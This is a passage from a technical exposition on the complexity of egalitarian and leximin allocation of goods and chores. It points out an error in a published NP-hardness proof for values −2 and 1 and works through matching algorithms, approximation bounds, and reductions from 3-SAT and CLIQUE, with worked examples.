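One published theorem contradicts the new algorithm unless P = NP. In their 2025 conference paper, Fitzsimmons and colleagues state that finding an egalitarian allocation is NP-hard whenever there is one negative and one positive value and the negative one is larger in absolute value. Values −2 and 1 meet this condition, but they are also a special case of −2, 0 and c (with c = 1), which Vu and colleagues' algorithm solves in polynomial time.

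The mistake is in the theorem. The conference paper omits the proof, but Fitzsimmons and colleagues give it in the appendix of the full version. The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause contains at least one true literal. Each clause lists three literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. In the variant used here, every variable occurs twice in plain form and twice negated.

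For values −p and c and a formula with n variables, the construction has these parts:

- Each variable gives four literal objects, two for its plain form and two for its negation. It also gives two agents, one who wants the two plain objects and one who wants the two negated ones.
- Each clause gives an agent who wants the objects for its three literals. There are also some dummy agents who want every literal object.
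- Each clause agent and each dummy wants p − 1 private objects that nobody else wants.
- The two agents of a variable both want the same p − 2 shared objects.
- There are 3cn universal chores.

The values balance exactly, so an egalitarian value of zero again forces goods into groups of p. Some agent must take the shared objects of each variable, and can complete a group of p only by also taking both of that agent's literal objects. This sets the variable to true or false, and the clause agents must complete their groups with the remaining literal objects.

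When p = 2, however, p − 2 is zero, so there are no shared objects and both of a variable's agents can end up with nothing. This leaves the plain and the negated objects available to the clause agents at the same time, and the instance has an egalitarian value of zero whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

For example, the construction turns a formula with three variables and four clauses into twelve literal objects, six private objects and nine chores, to be divided among six variable agents, four clause agents and two dummies. Each clause agent can take their private object, one literal object they want and one chore, for a total of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. One dummy does the same. The other dummy takes the last private object, the seven remaining literal objects and the last four chores, for 8 − 8 = 0. The variable agents take nothing, so everyone has zero. This works for every such formula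 because each literal occurs twice and has two objects.

The algorithm has no corresponding problem at c = 1. Its parity formula holds for every odd c, and none of its steps requires a larger c. At target zero, an agent with g goods can absorb g/2 chores, rounded down. In the allocation just described, the five agents with two goods can absorb one chore each and the dummy with eight goods can absorb four, for a total of nine chores.

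The theorem is correct for every pair of values other than −2 and 1, but it adds nothing because *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* had already shown that those cases are hard. That paper covers the pairs whose negative value, in lowest terms, is at least 3 in absolute value. Among pairs whose negative value is larger in absolute value than the positive one, only −2 and 1 falls below that threshold.

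### Values −2, −1 and 1

The error affects one more entry in the classification. Fitzsimmons and colleagues also state that the problem is NP-hard for any two negative values and a positive one. Their proof relies on the faulty theorem when the values are −2, −1 and 1, and in that case computing a matching again gives the optimum in polynomial time. Their other arguments cover all the remaining triples.

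Suppose first that the target is zero. Every wanted object goes to someone who wants it, and its holder receives one token, worth one point. One token offsets a universal chore that its holder values at −1. Two tokens with the same holder offset any universal chore, since no agent values one below −2. A token can therefore be paired either with a universal chore that its holder values at −1 or with another token of the same holder, and each pair allows one chore to be assigned. The target can be reached exactly when at least H disjoint pairs can be formed.

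The same matching can decide who gets each object. For every agent who wants an object, the graph has a path from the object through a link vertex to that agent's token. The matching must cover every object and every link. Matching an object to an agent's link gives that agent the object and leaves the agent's token free. The links of the other agents who want the object must then be matched to their adjacent tokens, so those tokens can't be used for anything else. If the target T is positive, each agent must first set aside T tokens, and if T is negative, each agent gets −T extra tokens. Standard algorithms find the best matching that covers a required set of vertices.

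This method fails if a good is worth 2 or more, because several tokens then have to reach the same agent. The published proof works in that case. With values −2, −1 and 2, for example, both agents for a variable value the same good at 2, and the one who takes it must also take both of their literal objects, at −1 each, to end at exactly zero.

### Goods worth p or q

The same contrast between pairs and larger groups appears when every object is a good for everyone and each agent values it at either p or q, with p < q. An object is high for an agent who values it at q.

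For p = 2 and odd q, Vu and colleagues count how many objects an agent needs to reach the target. With k high objects, the number is

k + (T − q·k) / 2, rounded up

or just k if the high objects already reach T. The target is within reach exactly when some assignment of high objects makes these numbers add up to at most m, the number of objects available.

With q = 5 and T = 17, an agent needs 9, 7, 6, 4 or 4 objects when 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of them are high. The first high object saves two objects, the second saves one, the third saves two and the fourth saves none. An ordinary maximum-weight matching can miscount these uneven savings. If each agent had slots worth 2, 1, 2 and 0, the matching would fill the two slots worth 2 first and count a saving of four for an agent with two high objects, when the actual saving is three.

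Vu and colleagues therefore combine the second and third slots into a pair of vertices. An edge of weight 1 joins the two, and each has edges of weight 2 to the objects that are high for the agent. The pair contributes 1 if it holds no object, 2 if it holds one and 4 if it holds two, so the first object adds 1 and the second adds 2, as required.

From p = 3 the problem is hard even to approximate very closely. The proof again turns musicians into objects and bands into agents. Each band values its own members at q and everyone else at p, and there are extra goods worth p to everybody, q of them for each band that will not get its members. The average total is then at most pq. Everyone can reach pq only if each agent has either all p of their high objects or none, because

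q·k + p·l = p·q

forces k to be 0 or p when p and q have no common factor. If the puzzle has a solution, the egalitarian value is pq, and otherwise it is at most pq − 1. With values 3 and 4 these are 12 and 11, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below 12/11 unless P = NP.

A simple rounding method gets within a factor of √(3/2), about 1.22, of the optimum. It divides all values by p, so they become 1 and r = q/p. If r isn't a multiple of one half, the method rounds it down to the nearest multiple, a, and separately up to the next one, b. Doubling the values in each rounded instance makes them 2 and an integer, so the exact algorithms apply. The solution for a achieves at least a/r of the true optimum, and the solution for b at least r/b. The better solution therefore achieves at least √(a/b), which is lowest when a = 1 and b = 3/2.

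With values 4 and 5, r is 1.25 and the method guarantees five-sixths of the optimum. The guarantee is better when the two values are further apart. If r is 10.3, rounding changes r by only a few per cent, and the guarantee is about 98%. When p is at least 3, the best possible factor over all pairs of values lies between 12/11 and √(3/2).

Adding a third value makes allocating goods NP-hard whatever the three values are, as Fitzsimmons and colleagues prove using the same kind of formula. For values a < b < c, each variable has two agents who both value one object at c. The agent who doesn't get it needs both of its literal objects, worth b each. If c is at least 2b, everyone can reach 2b when the formula has a solution, and otherwise somebody gets at most a + b. So no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor below 2b/(a + b) unless P = NP. This gives the familiar bound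 of 2 for values 0, 1 and 2, and a bound of 4/3 for 1, 2 and 4. The construction also works when a is negative, so allocating a mixture of goods and chores with two different positive values is NP-hard as well.

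## When the value of an object depends on the rest of the bundle

Additive values can't express that a soldier enjoys one shift in the warm kitchen but resents a second. To cover such cases, the value of an object must depend on what else its holder has. When the possible values come from a small set, an exact optimum can sometimes still be computed efficiently. But even with only the values −1, 0 and 1, finding a rough approximation can be NP-hard.

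The marginal value of an object to an agent is the amount it adds to the value of the bundle the agent already holds. A valuation is submodular if the empty bundle is worth zero and an object never adds more value to a bundle than to a subset of that bundle. In the valuations below, every marginal value also comes from a fixed set, such as −1, 0 and c. Additive valuations whose object values come from that set are a special case.

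Suppose Cara and Dan divide two kitchen shifts, k1 and k2, and two driving shifts, d1 and d2. For Dan, each driving shift adds 3 and each kitchen shift adds −1. For Cara, the first kitchen shift she receives adds 3, while the second kitchen shift and each driving shift add −1. So k2 is a good for Cara when she has nothing, but a chore once she has k1, because it lowers the value of her bundle from 3 to 2.

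When an object's value depends on the rest of the bundle, describing an agent's valuation may require a separate number for every bundle. Researchers therefore usually assume that an algorithm can look up an agent's value for any bundle, and they count these lookups, called value queries. An efficient algorithm uses polynomially many steps and queries.

### Order-neutral valuations

One can compute the value of a bundle by adding its objects one at a time and summing their marginal values. The order doesn't affect the sum, but it may change each object's marginal value. A submodular valuation is order-neutral if, for every bundle, the collection of marginal values is also the same in every order. Cara's valuation is order-neutral. Her two kitchen shifts add 3 and then −1, whichever comes first.

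Now let x be an evening pass and y an on-call shift that same evening. Being on call is no burden to someone who would have stayed in anyway, but it makes the pass useless. So x alone is worth 1, y alone is worth 0, and both together are worth 0.

| Order | First marginal value | Second marginal value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, then y | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| y, then x | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This valuation is submodular but not order-neutral. Order-neutrality can fail only when there are at least three different marginal values. If only two are possible, the size and value of a bundle together determine how many times each occurs, so adding the items in any order gives the same collection of marginal values.

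### Building an allocation in three parts

The leximin algorithm in *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* requires order-neutral valuations whose marginal values are all −1, 0 or c, where c is a positive whole number. It relies on splitting each agent's bundle into three parts. Add the objects in any order, and put each one in the c-part, the neutral part or the chore part according to what it adds. The order may affect which objects go where, but order-neutrality ensures that it doesn't affect how many go to each part. The bundle is then worth

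c · (number of objects in the c-part) − (number of objects in the chore part)

The algorithm first places as many objects as possible with agents to whom they add 0 or c, which leaves as few chores as possible. Counting both 0 and c as 1, and −1 as 0, turns this step into a problem with only goods. Yankee Swap, an earlier algorithm by Viswanathan and Zick, solves that problem. All the objects placed in this step start out in the neutral parts.

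Next, the algorithm builds the c-parts and spreads them as evenly as possible. It often has to move several objects at once. If Cara holds k1 and a third soldier, Finn, wants only k1, Finn can take it and Cara can replace it with k2. To find such chains, the algorithm uses an exchange graph whose points are the objects. An arrow runs from one object to another if the holder of the first could swap it for the second and still have a c-part of the same size. There are two kinds of useful path, both starting at an object that would add c for some agent:

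- If the path ends at an object that is in nobody's c-part, the agent's c-part grows by one object and nobody else's shrinks.
- If the path ends in another agent's c-part, one c-valued object in effect moves from that agent to the first.

The algorithm uses paths of the first kind for as long as there are any. It uses the second kind only when the agent who loses an object has at least two more than the agent who gains one, or has one more and comes later in a fixed numbering of the agents. (The published conditions have the "one more" on the wrong side, but the proof uses them in this form.)

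Choosing the wrong path can turn a neutral object into a chore. Suppose the first step put k1 in Cara's neutral part. If Cara then adds k2 to her c-part, she holds both shifts and her value is 2 instead of 3. She should have moved k1 into the c-part instead. The algorithm therefore gives weight 1/2 to any arrow along which an agent replaces an object with one from their own neutral part, and weight 1 to every other arrow. It then takes a path with the least total weight.

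This rule must also apply its preference to the first object on a path. A path with only one object has no arrows, so the paths consisting of k1 alone and k2 alone both have weight zero. If the algorithm picks k2, Cara ends up with both kitchen shifts and Dan with both driving shifts, for totals of 2 and 6, whereas the leximin totals are 3 and 5. With the addition, Cara takes k1, which avoids this problem.

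Only the chores remain, and each lowers the value of its recipient's bundle by 1. The algorithm gives them out one at a time, always to the agent who is best off at that moment. In the example, Dan has 6 and Cara has 3, so k2 goes to Dan, who ends up with 5.

We can spread the c-valued objects before considering the chores. To see why, suppose that Dan has at least two more c-valued objects than Cara in a leximin allocation, and that a path could move one of them to her.

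- If Dan has at least c chores, c of them can move to Cara along with the object. Neither agent is worse off, so the c-parts can become more even at no cost.
- If Dan has fewer than c chores, the object can move alone. Cara gains c, and Dan still has more than Cara had before. That would improve on a leximin allocation, which is impossible.

So there is always a leximin allocation whose c-parts are as even as possible. The argument requires c to be a whole number, so that one good offsets an exact number of chores.

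The algorithm runs in polynomial time because at most m paths can enlarge the c-parts, and it makes O(n⁴m²) exchanges between one such path and the next.

### Why c = 1 is different

The 2023 algorithm required order-neutrality as a separate condition. Fitzsimmons and colleagues later proved that the condition holds automatically when c is at least 2. Take any order of the objects in a bundle and swap two neighbours. Only their two marginal values can change, and the sum of the two must stay the same. These are the possible sums:

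| The two marginal values | Sum | Sum if c = 3 | Sum if c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1 and 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 and c | c − 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 and c | c | 3 | 1 |
| c and c | 2c | 6 | 2 |

When c is 2 or more, all six sums are different, so the sum determines the pair. A swap can then at most exchange the two objects' marginal values. Since swaps of neighbours can turn any order into any other, every order gives the same collection.

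When c is 1, two of the sums are 0, and a swap can turn 1 and −1 into 0 and 0, as happens with the evening pass and the spell on call. The bundle then has no definite number of goods or chores, and the algorithm can't treat its steps separately, because who should be on call depends on who gets the pass. It might place the spell on call with Cara as a neutral object and later give her the pass to raise her total by 1, but her total would stay at 0.

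Fitzsimmons and colleagues concluded in 2025 that finding an egalitarian allocation is NP-hard for submodular valuations with marginal values −1, 0 and 1. Their published proof is flawed because the marginal values it lists don't define a valuation: a bundle's value can depend on the order in which its objects are added. For example, a bundle of one "cover" object and two "element" objects is worth −1 if the cover object is added first and 0 if it is added last. The theorem is still true, since Vu and colleagues proved a stronger result in 2026 using a different proof.

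### Encoding a formula in conflict pairs

Their proof uses only valuations like the one for the pass and the spell on call. Each agent values every single object at −1, 0 or 1. An agent may also have conflict pairs, each made up of an object worth 1 and an object worth 0, with no object in more than one pair. Holding both objects of a pair costs one point:

v(S) = (sum of the single values of the objects in S) − (number of conflict pairs contained in S)

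Such a valuation is submodular, and its marginal values are always −1, 0 or 1.

The reduction starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with at most three literals per clause can be satisfied. It represents the formula as follows:

- Each variable gets a circle of agents, with one good between each pair of neighbours. Every agent values the goods on their left and right at 1. The number of agents is the number of times the variable occurs in the formula, or two if that is larger.
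- Each occurrence of the variable belongs to a different agent in its circle.
- Each clause gets one clause object. It is worth 0 to the agents whose occurrences are in that clause.
- Every other single value is −1.

There are exactly as many goods as agents, so if each agent in a circle gets one good, either all of them take the left one ("true") or all take the right one ("false"). The conflict pairs link these choices to the clauses. For each agent with an occurrence of a literal, the clause object conflicts with the good that the agent holds when the literal is false.

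If some setting satisfies the formula, everyone can have exactly 1. The agents take their goods according to the setting, and each clause object goes to an agent whose literal is true, so it causes no conflict.

Conversely, suppose every agent gets a value of at least 1. The agents' values add up to at most the number of goods, which equals the number of agents. So every agent gets exactly 1, each holds one good they want, and nobody holds a conflict pair or an object worth −1 to them. Each clause object must then belong to an agent whose literal is true, so the formula is satisfied.

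### The two-clause example

Vu and colleagues illustrate the reduction with the formula

(x₁ or not x₂) and (not x₁ or x₂)

Both variables occur twice, so there are four agents and four goods, plus the clause objects y₁ and y₂. Agents A₁ and A₂ belong to x₁ and share the goods g₁ and g₂. Agents B₁ and B₂ belong to x₂ and share h₁ and h₂.

| Agent | Literal | g₁ | g₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y₁ | y₂ | Conflict pair |
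|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | x₁, in clause 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | g₂ and y₁ |
| A₂ | not x₁, in clause 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | g₂ and y₂ |
| B₁ | not x₂, in clause 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | h₁ and y₁ |
| B₂ | x₂, in clause 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | h₁ and y₂ |

If x₁ is true, A₁ takes g₁ and A₂ takes g₂; if it is false, they swap. If x₂ is true, B₁ takes h₁ and B₂ takes h₂; if it is false, they swap as well. The four settings give these results:

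| x₁ | x₂ | Who can take y₁ without conflict | Who can take y₂ without conflict | Best smallest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | A₁ | B₂ | 1 |
| false | false | B₁ | A₂ | 1 |
| true | false | A₁ or B₁ | nobody | 0 |
| false | true | nobody | A₂ or B₂ | 0 |

In the third row, for example, A₂ holds g₂ and B₂ holds h₁, and both conflict with y₂, so whichever of the two agents takes y₂ drops to 0. The egalitarian value is 1 because the first two settings satisfy the formula. Adding the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or not x₂" would rule out those two settings as well. The instance would then have eight agents, eight goods and four clause objects, and its egalitarian value would be 0.

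### No finite ratio, even with tiny values

The egalitarian value in this construction is always 0 or 1. Any setting of the variables, even one that doesn't satisfy the formula, gives an allocation in which every agent's value is at least 0. Each clause object goes to any agent with an occurrence in that clause, and no agent has more than one occurrence, so no agent receives more than one clause object.

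Deciding whether the optimum is 1 or 0 is therefore NP-hard, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any finite approximation ratio unless P = NP. The approximation result holds even if the optimum is known to be 1. It also holds when each agent wants only two goods and has at most one conflict pair.

A finite approximation ratio can also be impossible for additive mixtures, even when the values are small. For example, the hardness proof in *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* shows that with values −3 and 1, it is NP-hard to decide whether every agent can get at least 0. Adding one private good per agent, worth 1 to that agent and −3 to everyone else, raises this threshold to 1, which rules out a finite ratio unless P = NP. But with additive values of −1, 0 and 1, the exact optimum can be computed in polynomial time. The instances with conflict pairs use the same three values, so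 all their difficulty comes from the conflicts. Chores matter too, because submodular valuations allow a finite ratio when there are only goods. *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations* (2026) lists a factor of order m^ε for submodular goods, the same as for additive ones.

The reduction also rules out any additive error below 1, since an algorithm with a smaller error would have to find an allocation worth 1 whenever one exists. An error of 1 is easy to achieve on these instances, because any setting of the variables gives an allocation worth at least 0.

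### Chores worth −2

If the marginal values are −2, 0 and c, and c is even, dividing by 2 gives an equivalent problem with values −1, 0 and c/2. The three-part algorithm solves this problem when c is 4 or more. When c is 2, the values are −1, 0 and 1, and no finite ratio is possible.

When c is odd, every such valuation is order-neutral, because the possible sums of two marginal values (−4, −2, 0, c − 2, c and 2c) are all different. But Vu and colleagues prove that finding an egalitarian allocation is still NP-hard, so order-neutrality alone is not enough for an efficient algorithm. The three-part method relied on moving a good together with chores that exactly offset it, and no whole number of chores worth −2 can exactly offset a good with an odd value.

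A matching that accounts for whether numbers are odd or even overcomes this obstacle when all valuations are additive, but the problem becomes hard again if even one agent has a non-additive valuation.

The proof starts from CLIQUE, the problem of deciding whether a graph with k vertices contains s vertices that are all joined to one another. Each vertex becomes one agent, called a pair agent, and a pair of objects. There is one more agent, the collector. The remaining objects are private objects and c(k − s) universal chores worth −2 each.

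- A pair agent values both objects of their own pair, and 2k private objects, at c each. Everything else is worth −2 to them, and their values are additive.
- The collector values 2k − 2s private objects at c each. The first 2s objects from the pairs normally add c each as well, and any beyond that add −2.
- There is one exception for the collector. If the pair objects they hold are exactly s whole pairs, and the vertices of those pairs are not all joined, one of the 2s objects adds −2 instead of c.

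The target is T = 2ck. The agents' totals add up to at most (k + 1)T, so every agent can reach T only if each gets exactly T and no value is wasted.

A pair agent reaches T with the private objects alone. If they also keep both objects of their pair, they have 2c extra, which c chores worth −2 each offset exactly. If they keep just one, they have c extra, and since c is odd, no number of these chores can bring them back to exactly T. So each pair agent keeps both objects of their pair or neither. The collector gets the remaining pairs and needs exactly s of them at full value, which is possible only if their vertices form a clique.

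In the example that Vu and colleagues give, c is 3 and the graph has three vertices, with vertex 2 joined to vertices 1 and 3. The aim is to find two joined vertices, so s is 2 and T is 18. There are three chores. Vertices 1 and 2 are joined, and the following allocation uses their pairs:

| Agent | Private objects | Pair objects | Chores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | 2 | pairs 1 and 2 | 0 | 18 |
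| Pair agent 1 | 6 | none | 0 | 18 |
| Pair agent 2 | 6 | none | 0 | 18 |
| Pair agent 3 | 6 | pair 3 | 3 | 24 − 6 = 18 |

If the collector had pairs 1 and 3 instead, one object would add −2, for a total of 5 · 3 − 2 = 13.

If no vertices were joined, the highest possible minimum total would be 17. The collector can avoid the exception by taking pair 1 and one object each from pairs 2 and 3, which leaves pair agents 2 and 3 with one object each from their own pairs. One of these two agents takes one chore and ends up with 19, and the other takes two chores and ends up with 17.

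The same trick works for every graph, so the egalitarian value is T if there is a clique of the required size and T − 1 if there isn't. This means no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an additive error below 1 unless P = NP. The gap also rules out a scheme that gets within a factor 1 + ε in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε, but it is too small in relative terms to rule out a constant-factor approximation.

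Vu and colleagues also report that the number of value queries must grow exponentially, even when all agents but one are additive. The collector's valuation shows why. Suppose that an arbitrary rule, rather than the graph, determines which sets of s whole pairs have full value, and that at most one set does. A query about any other kind of bundle reveals nothing about the rule, and a query about s whole pairs tests only that one set. In the worst case, an algorithm that makes no random choices has to test every such set to find out whether the optimum is T or T − 1. With 40 pairs and s = 20, there are about 138 billion sets. This bound holds whether or not P = NP, because faster computation can't supply the missing information.

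In these instances, no marginal value is 0, so the problem is hard even when the only marginal values are −2 and c. The corresponding problem for goods, with submodular valuations and marginal values of 2 and an odd number above 2, is still open.
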